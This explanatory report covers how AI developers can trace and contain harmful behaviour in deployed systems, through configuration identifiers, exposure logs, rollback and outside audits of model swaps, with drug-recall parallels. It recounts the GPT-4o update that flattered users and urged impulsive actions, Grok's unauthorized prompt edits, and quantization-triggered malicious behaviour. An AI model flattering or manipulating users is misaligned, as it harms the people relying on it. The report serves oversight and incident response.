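# Designing AI deployments so that harmful behaviour can be traced and contained quickly

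## The parts of a deployed AI system and the course of an incident

Traceability lets the developer of an AI product find which part of a live system is causing harm, and containment lets the developer stop that harm without switching everything off. Tracing and containing harm has become a bigger problem as the products have grown. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its chatbot ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. OpenAI changes the system behind ChatGPT many times a year, and a faulty change can reach nearly all of those users within a day or two. The developer then has to work out what went wrong, who received the change and how to undo it, while people are still using the system.

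One difficulty is that the model alone does not determine an answer. A deployed AI system's *configuration* is everything that determines how it answers, and changing any part, however small, produces a different configuration. The table lists the usual parts. The speeds are rough and vary between companies.

| Part | What it does | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, fixed by training, that hold what the model has learned | The developer's training teams | Weeks to train a new version, about a day to move traffic between finished ones |
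| System prompt | Instructions placed ahead of every conversation | Any employee with access to the text; business customers, for their own products | Minutes to hours |
| Settings | How much randomness goes into word choice (sampling), how long the model reasons | The developer sets defaults; users can override some | Minutes |
| Router | Picks which model answers a given message | The developer | Minutes, and its choice can differ from one message to the next |
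| Safety filters | Separate programs that screen questions and answers | The developer | Hours for a threshold, longer for a retrained filter |
| Tools | Web search, image generation, running code | The developer, and whoever operates an outside service | Any time, sometimes without the developer's knowledge |
| User memory | Notes carried over from earlier conversations | The user, and the system as it saves new notes | Continuously |
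| Personality options | Styles of reply that a user can select | The developer writes them, the user picks one | At once |
| Serving software | Runs the model on servers and assembles the text it receives | Engineers, through ordinary software releases | Hours, or longer where users must install an update |

The weights are the slowest of these to rebuild. GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT in early 2025, received five major updates in its first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, OpenAI trained a base model on examples of good responses and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training shifts the model toward answers that score well. Each update produces a *snapshot*, a version that does not change after release.

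Operators can change a model's behaviour just by editing its prompt. In January 2026 OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through the system prompt alone, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Unauthorized edits can be just as easy. VentureBeat, citing a statement from Elon Musk's company xAI, reported that at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025 someone made an unauthorized edit to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot xAI runs on the social network X. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

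Well-meant edits can also make a system worse. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the prompt of its programming assistant Claude Code that capped most final replies at 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Broader tests run afterwards, described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

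Settings can change by accident. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning at its Standard and Light levels, and accidentally shortened the Extended level too, which people pick when they want more reasoning. OpenAI restored the Extended level on 4 February, after its users had been getting less reasoning under the same label for 25 days. Routing can also change which model replies. ChatGPT has sent messages that showed signs of acute distress to a different model from the one the user had chosen, so two replies in one conversation can come from different weights.

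A fault that appears in one part of the system can also spread to others. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces a harmless example, a habit of mentioning goblins that OpenAI's models developed from late 2025. Users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy" received 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. This led investigators to a reward signal, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, that gave higher scores to answers containing creature words. During training, the habit had spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never launched with it, still mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause. The fault was now in the model's weights, so removing the personality option could not fix it.

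### Finding the cause and stopping the harm

*Attribution* means establishing which configuration, component or change caused a harmful behaviour. *Containment* means stopping or limiting further harm, whether or not anyone knows the cause. In real incidents, either can come first.

In Grok's second scandal of 2025, xAI contained the harm before it found the cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot brought back deprecated instructions and changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI paused the replies, Musk then said the bot had been too compliant with users, and xAI traced the fault to the code only later. The pause worked without a correct explanation, but it disabled the whole feature.

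An incident in Claude Code followed the opposite order. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen, and it told users about the change inside the product. Users soon began complaining that the assistant seemed less intelligent. Anthropic knew what it had changed, but first tried making the setting easier to find. Most users stayed on the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, 34 days after making it. The delay came from Anthropic's judgment that the tradeoff was worthwhile, so a tracing tool would not have shortened it.

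A caching bug introduced on 26 March was harder to diagnose. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for more than an hour, to save users money when they resumed. Instead, the code cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's own testers, and finding the root cause took over a week. Meanwhile, the effort change was affecting a different group of users on a different schedule, and together the faults looked like a vague, general decline.

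### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented incident of this kind concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o from Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April 2025. OpenAI's release notes listed better handling of saved memories, stronger problem-solving in science and subtle changes to the way the model responds.

The update had been through four kinds of check. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before launch, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. Safety evaluations, the ones that could block a launch, focused mostly on malicious users. None of the checks in the launch process tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of real users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and the users who got the new version liked it. Finally,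 some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each candidate model said this one "felt" slightly off.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reported what happened inside OpenAI, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful. One known internally as HH won the A/B test, partly because its users were more likely to come back daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate people in over-the-top language, and opened a Slack channel about the problem. OpenAI launched HH anyway because of its test results, and has since called the launch the wrong decision. An A/B test that measures approval can hardly detect that a model is too eager to please,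 and here users' daily returns, a symptom of the fault, counted as a success.

Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. More seriously, the model's replies validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday 27 April staff were clear the behaviour was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of it. On Monday they started a *rollback*, which returns traffic to an earlier configuration. It took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. In a Tuesday afternoon post quoted by Fortune, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said free users were fully back on the old version and paid users would hopefully follow later that day.

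The emergency patch briefly misled people about the cause. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now "found an antidote". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, obtained the old and new prompts and compared them. The old one instructed the model to try to match the user's vibe, and the new one instructed it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", so the vibe instruction appeared to be the cause. OpenAI later confirmed that it was not, and that the new prompt was a stopgap during the rollback. A prompt can suppress a fault in the weights, so a successful patch is weak evidence about where the fault came from.

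Accounts of the cause differ somewhat. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams reviewed the ingredients of HH at a meeting on the Monday and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's longer explanation, published that Friday, was more cautious. The update had combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. Each had looked beneficial individually, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. A new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If that is right, the cause was a combination of changes that no single team had made, and testing each change separately could not have exposed it.

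The rollback also left users with a flawed product. It restored a late-March version, internally called GG, which Altman had implicitly criticised when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going further back would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Company leaders had been receiving strange emails since March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them.

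### Three delays and a sum

This incident involved three delays, each best measured from the moment a change first reaches users. The *detection delay* lasts until the developer recognises that the harmful behaviour is real, which took about three days for HH. The *attribution delay* lasts until the developer knows the cause, and its length depends on how specific an answer is needed. The new release was suspected almost immediately, but the assessment of how much each ingredient contributed was still provisional eight days after launch. The *containment delay* lasts until the harm stops or falls to a tolerable level. The prompt patch partially contained the harm after three and a half days, and the rollback finished after about five.

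What the delays cost depends on how many people are using the product in the meantime. *Exposure* is the number of uses, or users, that a given configuration has served. Let N be the exposure in a given hour and d the excess harm rate, meaning the share of uses that end in harm under the new configuration minus the share under the old one. If containment comes after T hours, the expected number of extra harmful events H is

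H = N₁d₁ + N₂d₂ + … + N_T d_T

A rough calculation shows how harm adds up over the incident. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users visited once a week, about 3 million would arrive every hour. Suppose, for illustration, that the update did harm in one extra visit per 100,000, or 30 events an hour at full rollout. Suppose also that the rollout climbed evenly from Thursday noon to Friday noon, the Sunday midnight patch halved the rate, and the rollback ran evenly from Monday noon to Tuesday noon. The climb then adds 360 events, the 60 hours until the patch add 1,800, and the remaining day and a half adds 360, which would have been 720 without the patch. About 70% of the harm falls between full rollout and the patch.

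The formula does not include the attribution delay, which matters only when the developer will not act before knowing the cause, or acts on a wrong one. For faults of behaviour, detection is usually the harder constraint. When a routing error locked some users out of ChatGPT on 3 September 2026, OpenAI had a fix in place in 34 minutes, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Failed requests show up on an error counter, but flattery goes unnoticed there unless somebody has built a counter for it. By contrast, in June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had picked up a rise in content flags.

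The excess in d also depends on which version is chosen for comparison. Measured against GG, the harm from HH ended with the rollback, but measured against ChatGPT before the sycophantic updates, it continued into the summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries date the release of GPT-5, a less validating default model, to August. Raw counts don't measure the excess either. After that release, OpenAI estimated from a sample that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but many of them would presumably have shown such signs without a chatbot.

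The formula's main weakness is that it also counts every event alike. The two reporters' newspaper, The New York Times, found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The article does not break these cases down by model version. Doing so would require a record of which version answered each person on each day, and even then a version could still affect conversations after its withdrawal, through long conversations and saved memories.

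Other industries have long worked on the same problem. Software companies use the *canary release*, in which they apply a change to a small share of traffic first and compare it with the old version before extending it to the rest. This keeps N low during the hours when the change may have an unnoticed fault.

Drug manufacturers print a lot number on each package, and distributors record where each lot went. When one lot turns out to be contaminated, a *drug-lot recall* removes that lot and leaves the others on sale.

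An aircraft maker sends airlines a *service bulletin* that identifies the affected aircraft and sets out the inspection or repair, because the aircraft belong to the airlines. OpenAI is in a similar position with gpt-oss-120b. It published the model's weights in August 2025 for other people to run on their own machines, and it cannot roll back those copies.

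## Giving every running configuration its own identifier

AI developers need a *configuration identifier* for their systems, equivalent to a drug maker's lot number. It is a unique, unchanging label for one exact configuration, and the system records it with every use. A model name doesn't identify a configuration, because a developer can change a great deal about a system without changing the model's name.

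On 22 September 2026, OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding pictures, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The models' names did not change, so a customer who had logged only the name could use only the date to tell faulty answers from sound ones.

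A date doesn't show which configuration handled a request if two were running at once. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before the company detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). The other 84% used the same model name at the same time and were unaffected.

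Recent engineering work versions the whole system. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a review of how software development changes when a product contains learned models, defines a configuration as six items, c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e): the code, a snapshot of the data, the definitions that transform that data, the model's weights, the prompt and the runtime environment. The behaviour users see, B(c), depends on all six, so anyone who wants to reproduce last month's behaviour has to pin them all. Alenezi admits that researchers have not measured well how much such practices improve results.

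The same reasoning applies to rollback. Suppose a developer has used three snapshots and four prompts over the past year. Of the 12 possible combinations, perhaps only four ever served users. If engineers restore an old snapshot but keep the current prompt, they may be running a combination that nobody has tested, whereas restoring a whole configuration gives them one that has already run.

### Building the identifier

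The method starts with a *manifest*, a file that lists every component of the system with its exact version. The developer then runs each component through a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end, it begins ef537f25.

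Suppose an assistant's system prompt contains the line "Answer in plain English." On Tuesday an engineer changes it to "Answer in plain English, in under 100 words." The digests in this table are invented and cut to six characters.

| Line of the manifest | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9c41e0 | 9c41e0 |
| System prompt | 27d8b3 | e05f6a |
| Default settings | 61aa09 | 61aa09 |
| Router rules | f3127c | f3127c |
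| Safety filters | 08be55 | 08be55 |
| Tool definitions | d94f20 | d94f20 |
| Serving software | 7e6c1b | 7e6c1b |
| **Identifier** (digest of the seven lines above) | 4b7a1d | c93e82 |

The edit changes the prompt's digest, which changes the identifier, because the identifier is a digest of the whole list. If complaints rise on Tuesday afternoon, an engineer can compare the two manifests and see that only the prompt differs. If the team removes the new words on Wednesday, the identifier goes back to 4b7a1d, because the identifier depends only on content. With a plain counter, Wednesday's system would have had a third number, and engineers couldn't have told from it that the system was the same as Monday's.

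Six characters would be too few. With twelve, a company running 10,000 configurations would have about a 1 in 5.6 million chance of two sharing an identifier by accident. The list also needs a fixed order and format, or reordering the file will produce a new identifier for an identical system.

Deciding what belongs in the manifest is harder. If the developer hashes each user's saved memories, nearly every user gets a unique identifier, so it no longer groups users who share a configuration. Experiments also multiply identifiers, since ten independent on/off tests running at once make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. A workable compromise is to hash everything the developer ships and log the router's choice, the live experiments and the user's own settings in separate fields beside the identifier. Some parts cannot be hashed at all. For example, a developer can pin the version of its search tool,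 but the web pages it searches will still change.

The server should compute the identifier from what it has loaded, after its software has assembled the final prompt, and attach it to the response. An identifier computed from files in a code repository describes only what the developer intended to run.

The last step is to forbid changes that bypass the manifest. Servers load only configurations whose identifiers are on an approved list, and people can add to that list only through review. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025), a survey of failures in AI-assisted programming, describes using version control, testing and logging for prompts, as for production code. Review takes time, and OpenAI's midnight prompt patch during the GPT-4o episode shows why a developer also needs an emergency route. An emergency change can skip the wait for a second reviewer and still get a manifest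 entry, since hashing a prompt takes no noticeable time.

### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI's chatbot shows what happens without such a barrier. After Grok began bringing up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations, xAI posted a statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces. The unauthorized prompt edit of 14 May had circumvented xAI's existing code review for prompt changes. The company promised extra checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, a team watching Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It had already had a warning. In February, xAI blamed an employee for pushing an unapproved prompt change that briefly made Grok censor sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump, according to Engadget's *Grok kept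 talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

Publishing the prompts put xAI ahead of some competitors. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found no such disclosure from OpenAI or Google DeepMind for their frontier systems. But the old instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts that month entered the prompt through an upstream code update, which the May promises had not covered. xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed the update. It blamed the prompt, not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

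In its apology, xAI quoted some of the faulty instructions, including one telling Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this text appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's public prompt repository. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically with each deployment. Even that might have missed the July text if it copied only the prompt file, because the text came from code. A digest of the finished prompt would have changed with the first bad reply, and a server that rejected unknown identifiers could have stopped at that point. According to Engadget, the xAI team said it removed the deprecated code and refactored the whole system.

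Such a gate stops only unapproved changes. OpenAI approved the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so a perfect manifest would have recorded it and the gate would have let it through.

### What providers offer their customers

Companies that build products on another company's model usually reach it through an API, which lets their software send requests to the provider, and they depend on the provider to tell them what has changed. Some model names in an API refer to one snapshot. Others are *aliases*, which the provider can point at a different snapshot at any time. OpenAI's chat-latest is an alias for whatever model ChatGPT currently offers. OpenAI pointed it at a different snapshot on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and recommends other models for production use.

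The form of a model name doesn't reliably show whether the name is fixed or an alias. Before its 4.6 generation, Anthropic put the snapshot's date in the full name, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the newest snapshot. Starting with 4.6, the names have no date but are still fixed. Anthropic calls it "a common misconception" that claude-sonnet-4-6 is an alias for the newest snapshot. Even a fixed name may not identify the model that answered, because customers can use an option that retries a request on another Claude model when a safety classifier refuses it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*.

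OpenAI's older models have dated snapshots such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that snapshots "lock in a specific version" but lists only one name, gpt-6-astra, with no date. Even a dated snapshot pins only the model, so it does not protect against faults like the image bug in Sol and Luna.

For a while OpenAI offered something closer to a configuration identifier. In November 2023 it added a system_fingerprint field to its responses, a code for the backend configuration that had produced the answer. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) told developers to expect different outputs when the code changed. Microsoft documented the same field for its own service. One developer reported in a forum post, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, that four calls to a single model name had returned one code three times and another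 once. The developer called the field nearly useless for tracking updates, which seems too harsh, since two codes are what one would expect if OpenAI was running two backends at once. The problem was that customers had no manifest for the codes, so they couldn't learn what differed between the configurations.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated, and its sample response identifies the configuration only by model name and service tier. xAI's 2025 documentation, in a copy hosted as Apidog's *Fingerprint*, described a more specific code that would change whenever model parameters, server settings or infrastructure changed.

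Providers warn customers before removing a model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster exit. In October 2026, however, it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Software can read a model's shutdown date from the API. After a shutdown, most customers can no longer rerun the old snapshot to check whether it caused a harm. OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the end date for stored prompts and told customers to move them into their own code, so customers must version them themselves.

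### Detecting a change from outside

People who can't see a provider's manifest can still compare outputs. In an early attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The study showed how far an update could shift behaviour, but it did not test for secret updates, since OpenAI had openly released these as separate versions. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that the approach takes thousands of queries. A later project, DailyBench, benchmarked five models four times a day and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

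Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question into a statistical test. An auditor sends the same prompts to the suspect service A and to a trusted copy of the model B, and collects several answers from each. The test measures

MMD² = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 S(A, B)

where S is the average similarity between pairs of answers, for instance how often the same word fragment appears in the same position. If A and B run the same model, an answer from A resembles B's answers as much as it resembles A's own, and the total is close to zero. To judge how far from zero is suspicious, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and sees how large the total gets by chance. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it caught a typical distortion about three times in four. In the summer of 2024,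 11 of 31 commercial services offering four Llama models gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

The test weakens when a provider swaps only some of the traffic. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that with a fifth of the answers replaced, its power fell to about 5%, which is no better than its false alarm rate. Differences in serving software also produced false results. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of queries needed. If a share ε of requests goes to the substitute, and each of those exposes it with probability q, then m queries all miss it with probability of about e^(−εqm). Keeping that below δ takes

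m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

queries. In an experiment on a very small model, a tenth of the traffic went to a copy that stored its weights in 4 bits instead of 16. The best probe had q = 0.42, so 72 queries were enough for δ = 5%. A poorly chosen probe had q = 0.06, barely above the 5% false positive rate, and could not expose the swap.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cut the cost sharply by using more of what the service returns. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back and averages each token's log probability over 10 requests. These numbers vary, partly because a server's results shift slightly with the other requests it is handling, so the auditor uses shuffling again to tell this variation from a real change.

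On 290 slightly altered copies of five small models, this method scored 0.915 and model equality testing scored 0.670. The score is the chance that a test ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with this method and $146 with model equality testing. The researchers built this benchmark themselves around small changes, which probably favours their method. They also monitored 189 live endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two providers declined to give details, and two did not reply.

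Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the endpoints they surveyed return log probabilities, so their newer method does without them. It uses prompts on which a model's two top-scoring tokens are tied. Services let users set a *temperature*, and the lower it is, the more strongly the model favours its top-scoring token. If an update shifts one of the tied scores by 0.01, the odds between the tokens at temperature 1 go from even to 1.01 to 1, too small a change to notice. At temperature 0.001 they become about 22,000 to 1 (e¹⁰), and the service returns the same token almost every time.

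Each check takes three samples on each of five prompts and compares them with 50 reference samples per prompt. Three samples from an even tie match each other by chance one time in four, so checking only one prompt would cause frequent false alarms. All five prompts produce such matches together in about one check in 1,000. The method scored 0.9 on its benchmark, against 0.61 for the next best method at the same cost. While monitoring 53 endpoints for 23 days, it found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected a Mistral model's name to an entirely different model.

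Both methods depend on access that providers can withdraw. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature and returns no log probabilities, so neither method works on it as designed. Alarms can also mislead. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao and Huang, 2026) tested 16 models for a method of auditing relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models. Overriding settings could trigger an alarm even when the model had not changed. Such an alarm still helps in tracing a fault, because a changed setting is a changed configuration, but it does not prove that the relay swapped the model.

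In November 2026, *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* applied the idea to reasoning effort. An auditor sends pairs of requests, one at the level the customer paid for and one as a control. If the relay ignores the setting, either answer is equally likely to be better. If the paid answer is better often enough, the auditor certifies the service. The method certified 20 of 27 models. Failing certification is weak evidence of cheating, because extra effort may not improve a given model's answers much. A service that cuts effort only partly, as OpenAI did by accident to its Extended level in January 2026, might still be certified.

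None of these tests identifies the component that changed. They are perhaps more useful to the developer, who can run them on its own servers to check that each server behaves like the configuration in its manifest. This could catch bugs like Anthropic's in 2025, when requests reached misconfigured servers.

### Signed files and bills of materials

When a developer publishes weights for others to run, a digest lets them check that they have the right file, provided they can trust the digest. *Model signing* addresses this by having the publisher sign the digest with a private key, so that anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed exactly these bytes, but it is not evidence that the model behaves well or that a remote service is running that file.

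An *AI bill of materials* is an inventory of what went into a model or product, such as the base model, training datasets and software libraries. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for software inventories, have fields for models and datasets. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company can search its inventories for every product that used it. However, the supplier writes the inventory, and a signature proves who wrote it but not that it is complete.

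People often *quantize* a published model, storing its weights at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller machine. The new file has different bytes, so the original signature no longer covers it. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines quantized files in public registries that do not work at all, and cites research in which attackers made quantization trigger malicious behaviour. If someone signed either kind of file, the signature would still verify. The paper also describes a stricter check by Liu and Tsai, who tested whether they could rebuild a quantized file bit for bit from the publisher's full-precision version. A match shows that the conversion added nothing, though a mismatch may mean only that someone used a different version of the conversion tool.

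## Recording who was served by which configuration

A drug's lot number helps investigators only if somebody has recorded where the lot went, and a configuration identifier likewise needs a record of whom the configuration served. In the United States, Part 211 of the federal drug regulations requires manufacturers to keep two main kinds of record for each lot. The *batch record* describes how the company made the lot, including the ingredients with their own lot numbers, the equipment, the test results, and the people who carried out and checked each significant step. The *distribution records* give each buyer's name and address, the date, the quantity and the lot number. The manufacturer keeps both until at least a year after the lot expires, along with samples of the drug.

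Under Part 7, a recalling company sets a *depth*, which is how far down the supply chain the recall reaches (to wholesalers, pharmacies or patients). It then makes *effectiveness checks*, contacting buyers to confirm that they received the notice and acted on it. At the strictest level it contacts every buyer, and at lighter levels 10%, 2% or none.

An outbreak in 2012 tested this kind of tracing. On 18 September a doctor told Tennessee's health department about a patient who had developed fungal meningitis after a steroid injection near the spine. Investigators found more cases and traced the steroid to the New England Compounding Center, a pharmacy in Massachusetts, which recalled three lots on 26 September. Each lot number began with the production date. The oldest was 05212012@68, so nobody could have received the contaminated steroid before 21 May. Investigators used shipping records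 to find about 75 clinics and hospitals in 23 states, and those clinics' and hospitals' treatment records to find patients. *Fungal Infections Associated with Contaminated Methylprednisolone Injections* (Smith, Schaefer and colleagues, 2013) reports that by 19 October, health departments and clinics had contacted more than 99% of 13,534 people who might have received the steroid. By the following July, 749 people had fallen ill and 61 had died.

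Taking the vials off the shelves did not help people who had already been injected. They needed to hear that a new headache might be meningitis. Clinics' records did not always show which vial a patient had received, so the official case definition covered steroid that "definitely or likely" came from the three lots.

The United States has since been moving from tracing lots to tracing single packages. Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, each package of a prescription drug carries a barcode with a product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date, and companies pass this data on electronically when they sell the package. The full system was due in November 2023, but the Food and Drug Administration gave manufacturers until May 2025, wholesalers until August and larger pharmacies until November. The exemption for small pharmacies ran until 27 November 2026. Even under the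 full system, the electronic trail ends at the pharmacy, so linking a package to a patient depends on the pharmacy's own files.

Tracing also fails if the complaint doesn't include the batch number. This matters most for biological medicines, which are made in living cells and can vary between batches. Vermeer, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Traceability of Biopharmaceuticals in Spontaneous Reporting Systems*, found a batch number in only about a quarter of the side-effect reports on such medicines that the FDA received from 2004 to 2010. Klein, Scholl and colleagues (2016), in *Traceability of Biologics in the Netherlands*, examined 1,523 Dutch reports and could identify the brand in 76% of them, but only 5% gave a batch number. Manufacturers print the number on every package, but it is lost if nobody copies it into the patient's file before the patient falls ill. The Dutch researchers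 also surveyed hospital pharmacists and put most of the gap down to poor recording in hospitals.

Most complaints about AI systems are like the Dutch reports. A user who says that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice "last week" provides only a brand and a rough date.

### The exposure record

An *exposure record* is a log entry that links one use of an AI system to its time, cohort and configuration identifier. A *cohort* is a group of users or requests served by the same configuration over the same period. The table shows an invented record based on the earlier example, in which an engineer changed a system prompt on Tuesday to ask for answers "in under 100 words". In this version, only half the users, cohort B, received the change.

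| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Request ID | r-83f1 | Connects a complaint to this record |
| Time | Tuesday 15:42:07 | Places the answer before or after other events |
| User pseudonym | u-5c20 | Counts people as well as uses, and allows a later notice |
| Conversation | v-11d9 | Finds later replies that built on this one |
| Cohort | B | Allows a comparison with other users in the same hours |
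| Configuration identifier | c93e82 | Leads to the manifest, with the exact prompt and weights |
| Router choice, experiments, user settings | Large model, none, default | Covers what the identifier leaves out |
| Tool calls | One web search | Shows whether outside content played a part |
| Filter decisions | Health topic 0.91, allowed | Finds similar uses, and shows what the filter let through |

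Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the system leaves out a warning to stay under 100 words. The user complains on Thursday, after the team has gone back to Monday's prompt. An engineer who types in the same question sees a sound answer and, without a record of which configuration served the user, might close the case.

The complaint form sends the request ID automatically, so the engineer can open the record and find the configuration identifier, c93e82. A search for that identifier returns all 2.4 million uses of the configuration, by 900,000 people, from 10:05 on Tuesday to 09:40 on Wednesday. Very few of those people asked about medicines. Keeping only the uses that the filter scored as health questions leaves 41,000 people. If the company still has the text of the conversations, a search for answers about combining medicines cuts the list to 1,900. A team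 that holds the key to the pseudonyms can then write to those users.

The engineer should also search by conversation. Suppose 300 of the 1,900 continued the same conversation after Wednesday's reversal. The replies they then received carry the identifier of the sound configuration, 4b7a1d, so a search by identifier alone would miss them, even though the model still had the faulty answer in its context when it wrote them.

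If the complaint had arrived without a request ID, the engineer could have searched by the user's account and the approximate time, but an anonymously posted screenshot provides neither. A product can reduce the problem by putting a short code in the corner of each answer, where a screenshot will capture it, as a photograph of a vial captures the lot number.

When a business builds on a provider's API, the provider knows which business sent a request but often not which person asked the question. OpenAI and Anthropic both return a request ID with each API response. If the business stores that ID with its customer records, it can identify the people affected when the provider reports a faulty configuration. Otherwise, it knows only that it received responses from that configuration, not which customers got them.

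Exposure records need little storage. At 300 bytes each, a billion uses a day would produce 300 gigabytes a day, or about 110 terabytes a year, which fits on a handful of large hard disks, not counting backups. The conversation text takes more space and creates most of the privacy risk.

### Why agents need their own credentials

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The developer's logs record a chatbot's bad answers, but an agent can change things on other organisations' computers, which keep separate logs. Those logs usually identify a visitor by its network address and its *credential*, a key or password that proves who is asking. If a thousand agents use the same credential, their actions look like those of one visitor.

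A developer can issue a separate credential to each run of an agent. The credential should expire when the task ends and open only the services the task needs. The developer records the credential's serial number with the configuration identifier, the task and the person who started the run. An investigator who finds a suspicious deletion in a database log can then trace the credential to the run and its exact configuration. Engineers can also cancel one credential without stopping every other agent. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) list limited credentials and versioned logs among the basic parts of an agent system, but this is design advice and they did not measure it.

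OpenAI had not separated its agents in this way in part of its research environment. According to the company's technical report on a July 2026 incident, many research workloads shared one credential, by design, for an internal server that supplied software packages. After agent activity took that server down, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. Until then, the credential in a log entry could show that a research workload had acted, but not which one.

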